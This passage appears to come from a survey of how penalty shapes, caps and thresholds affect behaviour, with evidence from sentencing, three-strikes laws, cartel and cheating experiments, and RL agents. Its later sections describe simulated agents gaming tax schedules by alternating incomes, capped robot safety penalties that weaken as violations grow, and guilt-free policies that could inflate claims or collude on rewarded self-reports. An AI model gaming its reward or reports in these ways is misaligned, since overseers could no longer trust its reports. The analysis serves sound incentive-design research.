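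In *A Few Bad Apples?*, Goncalves and Mello (2021) used this bunching to measure racial discrimination. Officers wrote 34% of white drivers' tickets at 9 miles per hour over the limit but only 25% of minority drivers' tickets, according to a summary by Gigafact (2021). Goncalves and Mello estimate that 42% of officers discriminated.

Prosecutors can move a case in the opposite direction, toward a harsher penalty. Under US federal law, trafficking at least a set weight of a drug carries a mandatory minimum sentence of ten years, with limited exceptions. The Fair Sentencing Act raised the threshold for crack cocaine from 50 to 280 grams in 2010. *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* (Tuttle, 2025) examined about 50,000 crack cases from 1999 to 2015. The share with a recorded weight of at least 280 but less than 290 grams rose from 0.5% before the change to 3.8% afterwards.

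These cases involve 280 grams or more, the amount that triggers the ten-year minimum. Offenders trying to avoid that minimum would stay below 280 grams, so their avoidance cannot explain the increase. Prosecutors' case files also show a concentration at 280 grams that is absent from records of drug seizures.

The weight used in sentencing can exceed the amount that police seize, because prosecutors can rely on informants' testimony about other drugs or hold each member of a conspiracy responsible for the group's total. Tuttle estimates that 20–30% of prosecutors were responsible for the new concentration of cases.

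Plea bargains in which prosecutors negotiated larger weights down to 280 grams do not seem to explain the increase at that threshold. The share of cases above 290 grams did not fall, while the share between 50 and 280 grams fell by enough to account for about 80% of the increase (plausible range 48% to 114%). The concentration at 280 grams was also stronger in cases that went to trial, which plea bargaining cannot explain.

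Another possibility is that these defendants had trafficked much more than 280 grams, and prosecutors recorded only as much as they needed for the ten-year minimum. If so, the same prosecutors would have recorded about 50 grams under the old law. But the share of cases at 50–60 grams fell by only 0.5 percentage points, far less than the 3.3-point rise at 280 grams.

In June 2013, the Supreme Court ruled in *Alleyne v. United States* that facts triggering a mandatory minimum must meet a stricter standard of proof and, in cases that go to trial, be decided by the jury. In prosecutors' files, the share of cases at 280–290 grams fell from 9.1% in 2011–2013 to 6.8% in 2014–2016. If prosecutors had ample evidence for these weights, the stricter standard should have made little difference.

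The increase at 280 grams was 3.4 percentage points for Black and Hispanic defendants and 1.4 for white defendants. Before 2010, the two groups had almost the same distribution of recorded weights between 60 and 280 grams, so differences in the amount of drugs are unlikely to explain the gap. Tuttle finds that the gap was larger in states with more racial animus, measured by how often people searched Google for a racist slur.

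The 2010 law still shortened crack sentences overall, but prosecutors offset part of its effect by moving some cases up to the new threshold.

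## Laws under which the penalty stops rising

Mandatory sentences can make the penalty for a lesser crime the same as for a worse one. Between 1993 and 1995, 24 US states passed "three-strikes" laws, which impose very long prison terms on people with earlier convictions for serious crimes. The penalty under these laws rises steeply with the number of convictions, but on the last strike it may hardly depend on how serious the crime is.

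California's law, the harshest of them, took effect in March 1994. Each conviction for a serious or violent felony counted as a strike. For any further felony, someone with one strike received double the usual sentence, and someone with two received three times the usual sentence or 25 years to life, whichever was longer. The table applies these rules to a burglary and a robbery, assuming usual sentences of four and six years.

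| Earlier strikes | Burglary | Robbery | Extra penalty for robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| One | 8 years | 12 years | 4 years |
| Two | 25 years to life | 25 years to life | None |

One strike makes the penalty schedule higher and steeper, while two make it much higher but flat for every crime that usually carries a sentence of up to about eight years. In theory, the higher penalties should lead people to commit fewer crimes, and the flat schedule should lead those who still offend to commit worse ones.

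### Fewer crimes in California, or worse ones

Helland and Tabarrok (2007) studied Californians who had been tried twice for crimes that count as strikes. Some were convicted of such a crime both times, while others were convicted once of such a crime and once of a lesser offence. Which conviction a defendant receives often depends on luck, such as the quality of a witness or a lawyer, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Those with two strikes had 17–20% fewer felony arrests afterwards. The same comparison showed no difference in Illinois and New York, which had no three-strikes law.

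However, the groups were not quite alike, as people with two strikes averaged 7.6 earlier arrests and the other group averaged 8.5. The difference in later arrests was also largely confined to drug offences, where it was 31%. For the major violent and property crimes in the FBI's index it was close to zero, although the estimate was imprecise. Because the penalty for a third strike is both harsh and flat, the comparison measures the effects of harshness and flatness together.

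Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, tried to separate them using data on people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999. Iyengar compared offenders who had committed the same earlier crimes in a different order, which was supposed to give them different numbers of strikes, and looked at how the gap between them changed after 1994.

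People with one strike became 9 percentage points (18%) less likely to reoffend within two years, and people with two strikes became 14 points (28%) less likely. Those who did reoffend were more likely to commit a violent crime, by about 4 points after one strike and 9–10 points after two. Robbery and rape made up a larger share of their new crimes, and burglary a smaller one.

A flat schedule cannot explain the increase after one strike, because doubling every sentence widens the gap between burglary and robbery. Iyengar suggests that offenders may mind each additional year in prison less than the one before, so a doubled schedule feels flatter to them than it is.

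Alternatively, the law may have mostly deterred non-violent offenders. Suppose 50 of 100 people would have reoffended, 15 of them violently. If the law deters 14 of the non-violent offenders, 36 people reoffend, 15 of them violently. The violent share rises from 30% to 42%, although nobody has switched to a worse crime. Iyengar attributes about three-quarters of the fall in offending to non-violent offenders, so this could account for much of the result. Helland and Tabarrok's data show a similar pattern, with fewer drug arrests and little change in arrests for violence.

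Iyengar offers some evidence that at least a few offenders switched. Rapes that came with burglary or theft charges became more common relative to other rapes, which would happen if burglars had become more willing to attack someone during a break-in. People with no strikes also became 8 percentage points less likely to choose a crime that would give them a first strike.

Even on Iyengar's figures, violent crime fell overall. The drop in offending prevented an estimated 74,000 violent crimes a year, and the shift towards violence added 21,000. Part of the drop may reflect crime that moved to other states. Among people who reoffended, the share who did so outside California rose by 6 percentage points after one strike and 8.5 points after two. Nevada and Arizona were the most common destinations.

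A more basic problem is that Iyengar's comparison appears to rest on a misreading of the law. In Iyengar's example, a burglary followed by a theft counts as two strikes, but a theft followed by a burglary counts as one. *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws* (Marvell and Moody, 2001) describes the California law differently: any felony can bring the final sentence, but the earlier convictions must be for serious violent felonies. An ordinary theft is therefore not a strike in either order, and both offenders have one strike. Some of the people Iyengar treated as facing the flat schedule faced the doubled one, so the 9–10 point increase is weak evidence about flat penalties.

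### Homicide after three-strikes laws

Killing a witness is an extreme form of concealment. Suppose the police would catch a robber 50% of the time if the witness lives and 30% of the time if the witness dies. If robbery carries 6 years and murder 25, the robber expects 3 years in prison for sparing the witness and 7.5 for killing. If robbery also carries 25 years, the robber expects 12.5 years for sparing the witness and still 7.5 for killing, so killing becomes the better choice for the robber. Raising the sentence for murder to 50 years would reverse this again, because the robber would then expect 15 years for killing. The harsh sentence for robbery creates a motive to kill, and nothing offsets that motive when murder carries no further penalty.

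Usually, though, killing makes arrest more likely. US police solved 66% of murders in 1997 but only 26% of the robberies reported to them. Marvell and Moody therefore expect a three-strikes law to provoke murder only in rare situations, such as when a victim could easily identify the attacker. Even a few such cases would show up in the statistics. The United States had about six homicides for every 1,000 other violent crimes, so one more killing per 1,000 of those crimes would raise the homicide rate by about 17%.

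Marvell and Moody compared all 50 states from 1970 to 1998, controlling for age structure, income, unemployment and prison population. Three-strikes laws were associated with 10–12% more homicides in the short run and 23–29% more in the long run. The short-run increase is about 1,400 additional deaths a year across the 24 states with these laws. Other crimes hardly changed, so a general rise in crime does not explain the result.

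Some of the increase may have begun before the laws. Between 1990 and 1993, homicide rates rose by 4.4% in the states that would pass them and fell by 2% in the others. Marvell and Moody found increases of 4–5% in the three years before each law, none statistically significant, compared with 9–10% in the year the law took effect and the year after. New York also affects the comparison, because it had no three-strikes law and its homicides fell by 62% between 1993 and 1998. Removing its influence reduces the short-run estimate to 7–8%.

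The pattern across states is harder to reconcile with the theory. If flat penalties caused the killings, the effect should have been largest where offenders were most likely to face them. California had the harshest law and by July 1998 had sentenced 4,468 people under it, far more than any other state, yet its estimated change in homicide was between −3% and +3%. Most of the other states had hardly used their laws, and those with weaker laws showed increases as large as the rest.

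Marvell and Moody suggest that in California, deterrence and longer imprisonment may have offset the additional murders, and that elsewhere, offenders may have feared a law that prosecutors seldom applied. Both explanations are possible, but the study did not measure what offenders believed. Iyengar's results do not support the theory either, because murder became less common among the Californian offenders in Iyengar's study. Iyengar notes that the death penalty still made the punishment for premeditated murder more severe than the punishment for other crimes.

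Two other studies found similar associations. Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis (2004), in *"Striking Out" as Crime Reduction Policy*, examined 188 large cities from 1980 to 2000 and found higher homicide rates under three-strikes laws. *Unintended Consequences* estimated a 44% increase in killings of police officers under these laws, using data from 1973 to 1998. The average state had 1.2 such killings a year in the 1990s, so this is about one additional death per state every two years. Both studies rely on much the same changes in law as Marvell and Moody, so anything else that set those states apart in the mid-1990s could have affected all three results.

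The studies' findings on deterrence are largely compatible. Marvell and Moody found no fall in overall crime, while Helland and Tabarrok found 17–20% fewer arrests among people with two strikes. But if that group committed 5% of a state's crimes, a 20% fall would reduce the total by only 1%, too little to detect in state figures. The studies still conflict on violence. There is moderate evidence that three-strikes laws deterred some crime, but only weak evidence that their flat penalty schedule caused worse crimes.

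### Whether sentences follow the theory

In Mookherjee and Png's model of marginal deterrence, sentences should rise with the severity of the crime, but by different amounts in different states. States with a higher maximum penalty can raise penalties further for the worst crimes without flattening the schedule, and states with cheaper policing can afford more deterrence. Both kinds of state should impose longer sentences than other states, particularly for severe crimes.

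Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo (2019), in *Marginal deterrence at work*, tested these predictions on a 2004 survey of US prisoners held for crimes committed from 1953 to 2003. They ranked the crimes by severity using the federal sentencing guidelines. They used the death penalty as an indicator of a higher maximum penalty, and police wages as a measure of the cost of catching criminals.

Sentences rose steeply with the severity of the crime. The average sentence for first-degree murder was 30 times as long as the one for attempted trespassing, the least severe offence. The slope varied between states and was 23 times as steep in Oregon as in Minnesota. For the same type of crime, sentences were at least 19% longer in states with the death penalty, a difference of about 2.4 years for the average prisoner. Police wages one standard deviation lower were associated with sentences about 8% longer.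 Both relationships were stronger for more severe crimes.

These results fit the model, but they are correlations. Voters who favour harsh punishment may support both the death penalty and long sentences, whether or not they have thought about marginal deterrence. Such preferences don't as easily explain the link with police wages or the differences between more and less equal states. Under the model, a graded schedule matters most where people differ widely in what they gain from crime. Crinò and colleagues used income inequality as a rough measure of those differences, and found stronger relationships in more unequal states and none at the lowest level of inequality in their data.

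The study tests how states set sentences, not how offenders respond to them. Its closest evidence on offenders' responses is a comparison of states with high and low crime rates. In the late 1990s, high-crime states punished severe crimes less than other states did and minor crimes more, so their schedules were flatter. In the early 2000s they punished severe crimes more and minor ones less, and their crime rates fell faster, especially for violent crime. However, crime was falling everywhere, and the states with the highest rates had more room for a decline.

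### Penalties that rise with each offence

Three-strikes laws are an extreme version of the common practice of punishing repeat offences more heavily. Under US federal law, penalties double for repeat offences under the Clean Water Act and can reach ten times the base penalty for repeat violations of workplace safety rules. Dana (2001), in *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, points out that this practice is hard to reconcile with economic theory. A company that discharges waste into the ocean does the same harm on its first offence as on its fifth, so the harm gives no reason to raise the fine.

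Dana goes further and argues that fines should often fall for repeat offences. Because the best fine is the harm divided by the chance of detection, a violation that does $100 of harm calls for a fine of $1,000 if inspectors catch 10% of first offenders. If they then watch known offenders more closely and catch 25% of them, the fine for a second offence should be only $400. Doubling the original fine to $2,000 would make the expected fine $500, five times the harm.

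Detection becomes more likely after a first offence because investigators look first at people with a criminal record and regulators inspect past violators more often. A new violation may also prompt an audit that uncovers old ones. Dana considers the argument strongest for environmental, safety and labour rules, where violations often stay hidden until someone inspects, and weakest for crimes such as assault and murder.

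There may also be a psychological reason to penalize first offenses more heavily than repeat offenses. People tend to underestimate their chance of being caught until it happens, and afterwards the memory of the penalty makes another one seem more likely. The Czech drivers who stopped speeding after a single ticket behaved much like this.

Dana also gives two reasons for rising penalties. A first conviction damages a person's reputation more than a fourth does, so a rising legal penalty may only make up for a falling social penalty. Escalation, especially from a fine to a criminal charge, may also persuade people that the conduct is morally wrong, which leads some of them to comply even when nobody is watching.

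The case for falling penalties depends on enforcers learning more from the first offence than the offender does. If a company responds to its first fine by hiding its discharges better, so that its chance of detection drops from 10% to 5%, the formula requires a fine of $2,000 for the second offence instead of $1,000. But the higher fine may lead the company to hide even more.

### Firms that cannot pay for the damage

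Bankruptcy caps a firm's losses, just as limited wealth caps the fine a person can pay. Suppose an oil producer with assets of $1 million runs a 2% risk of a spill that would do $5 million of damage, and could remove the risk for $60,000. The expected damage is $100,000, so the precaution is worthwhile for society. But the firm can lose only its $1 million, so its expected loss is $20,000 and it does better to take the risk. An agent under a capped penalty gambles for the same reason.

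Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. An insurer that covers the other $4 million must charge at least $80,000 for the risk. If the insurer drops that charge for a firm that takes the precaution, the firm saves $100,000 in total by spending $60,000. The fine for a spill has not changed, but the firm now bears the cost of all the damage. This works only if the insurer can tell which firms have taken the precaution.

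Texas introduced a requirement of this kind for oil and gas producers in 2001. Firms had to buy private insurance for damages beyond their own assets, and insurers based premiums on each firm's finances and safety record (American Economic Association, 2019). Firms renewed their licences in different months, so the requirement reached otherwise similar firms at different times. Boomhower (2019) used this difference in timing in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*.

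Among small firms, environmental outcomes improved substantially and production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, but some high-cost production stopped. Small firms had the most to gain from bankruptcy protection, so the theory predicts the largest response from them.

The requirement made firms bear more of the cost of severe damage, but it also raised the cost of operating at all. The improvement may have come partly from safer operation and partly from risky firms producing less or leaving the industry. Both are useful if those firms were profitable only because other people bore their losses. But a drop in risky firms' output, or their exit, does not show that any particular firm became more careful.

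Protection against insolvency works only up to the amount it covers. According to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*, a company that operates 100 wells in Texas could satisfy the state's bonding rules with a single bond of $250,000. That is $2,500 a well, while plugging a well (sealing it at the end of its life) cost $20,000–40,000. The bond would cover roughly 6 to 12 of the 100 wells. Once the company's other assets are gone, the public pays to plug the rest.

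A company can also escape the cost by selling its wells to a firm with less to lose. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that US wells with low revenue are transferred especially often and tend to go to firms with lower revenue. In later years, the transferred wells produce about as much as similar wells but are less likely to be plugged. If the new owners were better at running old wells, production should have risen. Avoiding liability is a better explanation for the pattern, although some sales may have had other motives.

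This resembles splitting and relabelling violations, because the seller lowers its expected bill without changing the wells. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026) reports that Texas had more than 12,000 abandoned wells without a known or solvent owner in April 2026, 37% more than a year earlier. Market slumps also bankrupt oil companies, so the increase cannot be attributed to limited liability alone.

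Limited liability can protect a large company too, if a subsidiary owns the polluting plant. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold some parent companies responsible for cleaning up after their subsidiaries. Akey and Appel (2021) found that the affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5–9% relative to others. The subsidiaries did not produce more, but mainly invested less in pollution control. The ruling reduced how much a parent could lose without changing the rules on pollution, so this is more direct evidence about a cap than the three-strikes studies provide.

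### Fine caps for AI developers

New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for advanced AI systems that takes effect in January 2027, also caps its fines. For developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the threshold and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. By comparison, a cartel fine capped at 10% of revenue could reach $50 million for the smaller company and $1 billion for the larger.

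Like any fine with a low cap, this one gives a developer little reason to hide a first violation and no reason to limit a violation that already carries the maximum. Lawsuits, lost customers and the prospect of higher penalties for later violations could give the developer more reason to do both. The law is not yet in force, so there is no evidence of how developers respond to it.

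## Laboratory experiments on targets, fines and leniency

In a laboratory, researchers can set the penalty schedule and see both what people did and what they reported. Researchers who rely on tax and court records can rarely do either. The drawback is that most laboratory participants are students who play for an hour or two and typically earn the equivalent of €10–30.

### Pay targets and false claims

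Michael Jensen argued that linear pay would lead to less lying than targets do, but he relied mainly on examples from companies. Cadsby, Song and Tapon (2010) tested his argument in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* with 158 economics and business students in Canada. In each of seven paid rounds, the students had one minute to make as many words as they could from a set of letters.

One group earned $0.40 a word. A second group earned $3.60 for each round with nine or more words and nothing otherwise, so nine words earned the same under both schemes. In a third group, students earned the $3.60 if their output was at or above the 85th percentile of their session.

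Another student marked each workbook, but its owner could overrule the marks before writing down the totals that determined their pay. Nobody audited these claims during the session. But each student had received different letters in an extra unpaid round, so the researchers could later match each anonymous workbook to its claim.

| | Linear pay | Target | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct words per student | 41.6 | 43.8 | 42.4 |
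| False words claimed per student | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Students who made any false claim | 33% | 54% | 32% |
| Students who overruled a correct marker to claim more | 25% | 46% | 26% |

The target nearly tripled the number of false words compared with linear pay but did not significantly change output. The pattern is the same in the last row, which leaves out students who merely accepted a marker's mistake.

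Students were most likely to cheat when they had almost reached the target. In the statistical model, a student with a 50% chance of cheating after making eight words would have about an 18% chance after making seven. A student with eight words could earn $3.60 by falsely claiming one more, compared with $0.40 under linear pay.

Even so, most students passed up most of the money. Students who missed the target overruled a correct marker to get the bonus in only about 17% of the rounds where they could have. The average student was at least 19 words short of earning all seven bonuses, so a group that cared only about money would have claimed an average of at least 19 false words each, rather than 4.3.

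Some of the false words were probably honest mistakes, since students earned nothing from about a quarter of those they actively claimed under the target. Among claims that could affect pay, the target still produced more false words per round than linear pay (0.50 against 0.18), but the difference was borderline significant. Each scheme ran in a single session, so other differences between the sessions may have contributed to the gap.

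The ranking of the schemes might reverse for an agent that feels no guilt about lying. Cadsby and colleagues explain the results with a model in which guilt can grow with the size of the lie. If nothing deterred lying, linear pay would lead to unlimited false claims, whereas a target gives no reason to claim more than the target amount. One student on linear pay claimed 38 false words, almost half of the false words claimed by that group. A trained policy without guilt could behave more like that student than like the average one, unless something else deters large lies.

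The two schemes also call for different audits. Checking the largest claims would restrain cheating under linear pay, but people who cheat to reach a target don't need to report an unusually high figure. Cadsby and colleagues suggest random checks among those who claim to have reached the target.

Features of pay other than targets can also encourage cheating. In an online experiment, Vlassopoulos, Prowse and Gill found that random bonuses made workers cheat more (*Cheating in the workplace*).

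### Fines and leniency in laboratory cartels

Leniency reduces or waives the fine for a cartel member that reports the cartel. Because one member's report exposes the others to a fine, even waiving that member's whole fine can make joining a cartel riskier.

Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, put 156 students in Amsterdam into groups of three competing sellers. Each seller chose a price from 101 to 110, and the seller with the lowest price took the whole market and earned that price minus 100. If all three charged 110, each earned 3.33 points. If one seller charged 109 instead, that seller earned 9 points and the other two earned nothing.

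The same three people played together for at least 20 periods. In one version they could not communicate. In another they could discuss prices if all three agreed to, which counted as forming a cartel. A third version added a 15% chance of detection in each period and a fine of 10% of that period's revenue. The last version added leniency, so the first member to report paid no fine and the second paid half. Reporting cost one point.

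Groups formed cartels in 47% of periods when talking carried no penalty, 27% with fines and 13% with leniency. Prices were above the competitive level of 101 in 60%, 50% and 16% of periods, respectively. Under leniency, no cartel lasted more than one period, and at least one member undercut the agreed price in 97% of cartels, compared with about three-quarters in the other two versions.

The fines alone were too small to make a successful cartel unprofitable. If all three members charged 110, each member's expected fine was about 0.55 points, out of earnings of 3.33. Cartels still became much less common, so the participants were more cautious than the expected fines justified.

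Members also reported less often than was profitable. A member who alone undercut the others at a price of 109 risked a fine of 10.9 points. Even if nobody else reported, a 15% chance of that fine cost 1.6 points on average, more than the one point it cost to report. Yet only 51% of members who undercut the agreement and won the market reported it, though some of them had tied for the lowest price and so had less to lose. Of those who kept to the agreement and lost the market, 37% paid a point to report, although they had no revenue and so no fine to avoid.

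*Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) found that leniency can reduce the number of cartels without lowering prices overall. Participants in Stockholm and Rome set prices in pairs. Each earned 100 points when both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 when both charged 9. If one charged 7 while the other charged 9, the first earned 296 and the second earned 20. After each period, participants had an 85% chance of keeping the same partner.

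With enforcement, a cartel had a 10% chance of detection per period, and if it was detected, each member paid a fine of 200 points. Members could also report the cartel secretly before seeing their partner's price, or openly afterwards. Without leniency, a member who reported still paid the full fine. With leniency, a member who reported alone paid nothing. In the version with rewards, that member also received the 200 points the partner paid.

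| | No enforcement | Fines only | Leniency | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Average price, all pairs | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Average price within cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Decisions to undercut the agreed price | 56% | 42% | 37% | 78% |

Leniency more than halved the share of pairs in a cartel compared with fines alone. But the average price under leniency was about the same as with no enforcement, and under fines alone it was higher. The cartels that still formed charged more, so an authority that only counted cartels would have overestimated its policy's effect.

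The price of 7.0 under leniency makes the difference look somewhat larger than it was, because a report ended the cartel and any price war that followed counted as competition. In the period when partners first made an agreement, prices averaged 5.9 without enforcement, 7.0 with fines and 6.7 with leniency.

Fines stabilized cartels because members used them against each other. When only the partner had undercut the agreed price, 29% of members reported openly, although this cost them 200 points as well. In an additional test in Rome, Bigoni and colleagues removed the option to report, and the average cartel price fell from 5.0 to 3.6. In another test, participants met a new partner every period, so punishing the old one could not benefit them later. They still reported in 32% of such cases, which a payoff-maximizer would never have done.

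Under leniency, about 70% of the members who undercut their partner also secretly reported the cartel. This share rose from around 60% in the first five periods to more than 90% in the last five. After such a betrayal, pairs almost never formed another cartel, and prices stayed close to the competitive level. The prospect of losing all later cooperation may have kept the surviving cartels together.

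Rewards produced the lowest prices, mainly because cartel members could not trust each other. Members reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the same period the cartels formed, and many had apparently joined only to report their partner. No pair took turns reporting to collect the reward, although this could have cancelled out their fines. A more calculating agent might find that strategy, which is a concern for any scheme that rewards self-reports, including in language-model training.

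Leniency reduced the number of cartels in both experiments, but the results differ on whether it made the remaining ones less stable. Hinloopen and Soetevent kept the same groups throughout, so an early betrayal could damage collusion in every later period. Bigoni and colleagues changed participants' partners from time to time, so people could learn that betrayal was costly and start again. The experiments also differed in the number of sellers, the type of fine and the timing of reports.

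Both experiments let participants communicate only by exchanging prices. Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek (2020), in *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust*, let participants communicate freely and found that leniency had little effect. Real conspirators can also talk freely, so there is less reason to expect the same large drop in cartels outside the laboratory. The fines in the two earlier experiments, unlike those in many countries, also did not grow with the length of a cartel, so the results cannot be used to test the theory that growing fines lead firms to stop colluding.

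### Linear and convex fines

The cartel experiments varied who paid the fine and how much, but not how it rose with the size of the violation. Caffera, Chávez and Ardente (2018) varied this in *The deterrence effect of linear versus convex penalties in environmental policy*, where students in Montevideo played polluting firms. The linear fine was 133 experimental pesos for every unit over the limit. The convex fine was also 133 for the first unit, but about 199 for the second and 265 for the third.

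Some participants had a fixed limit, while others could buy and sell permits that each allowed one more unit. In the permit market, the chance of inspection was about 60%, so the first unit of violation carried an expected fine of 80 pesos, which made buying a permit the better choice at the predicted price of 74–80 pesos. With fixed limits, the chance of inspection was also high enough to make obeying the best choice. A participant who maximized their payoff would therefore never have broken the rule under either fine.

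Participants in the permit market broke the rules in 32.3% of decisions under the convex fine and 27.9% under the linear one. With fixed limits, they broke the rules in about 37% of decisions, and the shape of the fine made no significant difference. When obeying was the profitable choice, people cheated more than a payoff-maximizer would.

The average permit price was also higher under the convex fine, 79.2 pesos instead of 75.8, because sellers asked for more. Caffera and colleagues suggest that the higher price made obeying the rule more expensive and so led to more violations. This effect requires a permit market, which may be why it did not appear with fixed limits.

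The sizes of violations in the permit market give some support to the theory, since a fine that rises more steeply should discourage large violations. One-unit violations made up 22% of decisions under the convex fine and 14% under the linear one, while larger violations made up about 10% and 14%. These differences largely cancelled out, and the average violation did not differ significantly between the two fines. Because inspections always revealed the true figure, the experiment could not test whether a convex fine encourages concealment.

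People's knowledge of the schedule can also affect their behavior. In *Deterrence Effects of Enforcement Schemes*, telling participants only the minimum fine deterred lying more than giving them full information about the possible fines. The Czech drivers who did not know at what speed ticketing began also slowed down more than they needed to.

### A tax notch with and without evasion

The Pakistani tax records showed people bunching below notches, but often could not show whether they had earned less or only reported less. In *Tax Notches in the Lab*, Bernasconi, Buso and colleagues (2025) could observe both actual and reported earnings. They recruited 510 students in Venice, who earned €1 for each on-screen slider they moved to the correct position in two minutes.

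Students paid 40% of their income under one tax. Under the other, they paid 10% if they earned €10 or less and 40% of their whole income if they earned more. Some students under each tax could underreport their income, with a 10% chance of an audit and a fine of twice the unpaid tax. The fine rate was the same under both taxes, but the notch in the second tax created a notch in its fine. A student who earned €16 and reported €10 risked a fine of €4.80 under the first tax and €10.80 under the second.

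Students bunched at €10 whether or not they could evade. Those who changed how much they earned mainly reduced it to the threshold, while those who changed what they reported mainly raised it to the threshold, declaring more than they otherwise would have. Under-reporting fell from 49% of income under the proportional tax to 39% under the notch. Bunching in reported income can therefore reflect greater honesty as well as concealment.

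The notch may not be the only reason for the lower evasion. It also reduced the tax on a reported income of up to €10 from 40% to 10%, so honest reporting cost less there. A lower rate without a jump might have had a similar effect.

Both groups hid much less than would have maximized their expected income. Each euro of unpaid tax carried an expected fine of only 20 cents, so hiding everything was the most profitable choice on average. Under the proportional tax, a student who earned €15 kept €9 by reporting honestly and an average of €13.80 by reporting nothing. Some students may have disliked the one-in-ten risk of being left with €3. But Engel, Mittone and Morreale, in *Tax Morale and Fairness in Conflict*, found a pronounced willingness to pay tax in the laboratory even without enforcement, so fear of a fine is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A policy trained only to maximize income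 after tax and fines would lack this willingness to pay.

Muehlbacher, Hartmann and Kirchler (2023) found that people complied more when they stated how much tax they would pay than when they declared their income. Hiding income in these experiments only requires typing a lower number, whereas a real taxpayer may need false invoices or customers who pay in cash. Comparing two penalty schedules within the same experiment is therefore more informative than the exact share of income that students hid.

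## Simulated agents trained with penalties and budgets

Simulated agents are closer than people to the optimizing agent of the theory because an RL policy, unlike the students in the laboratory experiments, has no reluctance to cheat unless one is built into its reward. Few of these simulations were designed to compare penalty shapes, though. Most of the evidence comes from research on improving taxes, making robots safer or shortening models' answers.

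### Incomes that swing between tax years

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) at the software company Salesforce built a small simulated economy for their paper *The AI Economist*. Four agents with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the end of each year, the agents pay tax under a schedule with seven brackets, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among them. The researchers compared US federal rates, rates from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, and rates set by a planner that itself learned through RL.

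Under the Saez rates and the planner's rates, agents learned to alternate between high and low incomes. This lowers the tax bill if the marginal rate falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 in each of two years pays 80, while one that earns nothing in one year and 200 in the other pays 50. If the two rates were swapped, the steady earner would pay 20 and the alternating one 50. The same arithmetic makes gambling attractive under a capped penalty, but these agents varied their incomes deliberately rather than by chance.

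Zheng and colleagues attribute the behaviour to lower top tax rates. This explanation fits the Saez rates, which mostly fell as income rose, but not the planner's rates. The planner taxed income above 510 coins more heavily than the other schedules did, and applied its lower rate to income between 160 and 510 coins. Agents can gain from alternating between high and low incomes if the marginal rate falls anywhere within the range of incomes they can move between, even if it rises again at the top.

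*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), a revised version of the study, reports the same tax gaming, but not under the US federal rates, which rise with income. This contrast suggests that the tax schedule caused the swings, rather than another feature of the economy, such as the irregular income from building houses. Under the planner's rates, at least 64% more annual incomes fell in the lightly taxed bracket from 204 to 510 coins than under the other schedules, and 92% fewer fell in the bracket above it. These brackets are too wide to show whether incomes bunched just below 510 coins.

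The simulation made alternating unusually easy. An agent's dislike of work grew in proportion to its total labour, so working twice as hard one year and resting the next was no more tiring than working steadily. The agent also didn't need a minimum income each year. But sharing the tax revenue reduced the benefit of alternating, because each of the four agents got back a quarter of its own tax. In the example above, the saving of 30 would leave the agent only 22.5 better off.

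The agents could not misreport their incomes, so they shifted income between periods, much as Jensen's managers moved sales and expenses between years. Despite this gaming, the planner's schedule in the 2020 study scored 16% higher than the Saez rates on a combined measure of equality and productivity, which suggests that a schedule that invites gaming can still be the best one available.

### Penalties that shrink as violations grow

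Robot designers often stop or reduce an agent's reward when it breaks a safety limit. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, used a method of this kind to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. At each step, the program turns the robot's violations into a termination probability, δ:

δ = the largest, over all limits i, of pᵢ × min(cᵢ/mᵢ, 1)

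Here cᵢ is the size of the violation of limit i, mᵢ is a running estimate of the largest violation of that limit seen in training, and pᵢ is the maximum termination probability for that limit. The value of pᵢ is 0.25 for soft limits, such as joint speed, and 1 for hard limits, such as falling over. The program multiplies the reward for the current step and all later steps by 1 − δ, so a robot that keeps δ at 0.2 for five steps retains about 33% of its later reward.

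This is a capped penalty, because δ stops rising once the violation reaches mᵢ. It also removes marginal deterrence between limits, since only the worst violation counts. If excessive speed has already raised δ to 0.2, excessive torque that would alone give a δ of 0.15 adds nothing. Because mᵢ depends on past violations, one very large violation reduces the penalty for later, smaller ones. If mᵢ rises from 10 to 40, the δ for a violation of 10 under a soft limit falls from 0.25 to about 0.06.

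A further problem arises when the reward already contains a penalty, for example for using too much power. Let the reward be R − λψ, where R is the reward for the task, ψ is the power used and λ is the penalty per unit. After the reduction, the agent receives

(1 − δ)R − λ(1 − δ)ψ

The power penalty shrinks by the same factor as the task reward. High power tends to accompany the speed and torque violations that raise δ, so the penalty is reduced most when those violations are worst. If λ is 1 and δ rises in proportion to power, reaching 1 at ψ = 40, the remaining power penalty is 7.5 at ψ = 10, 10 at ψ = 20, 7.5 at ψ = 30 and zero at ψ = 40. Beyond that point it stays at zero, so the agent loses no reward by using 400 units instead of 40.

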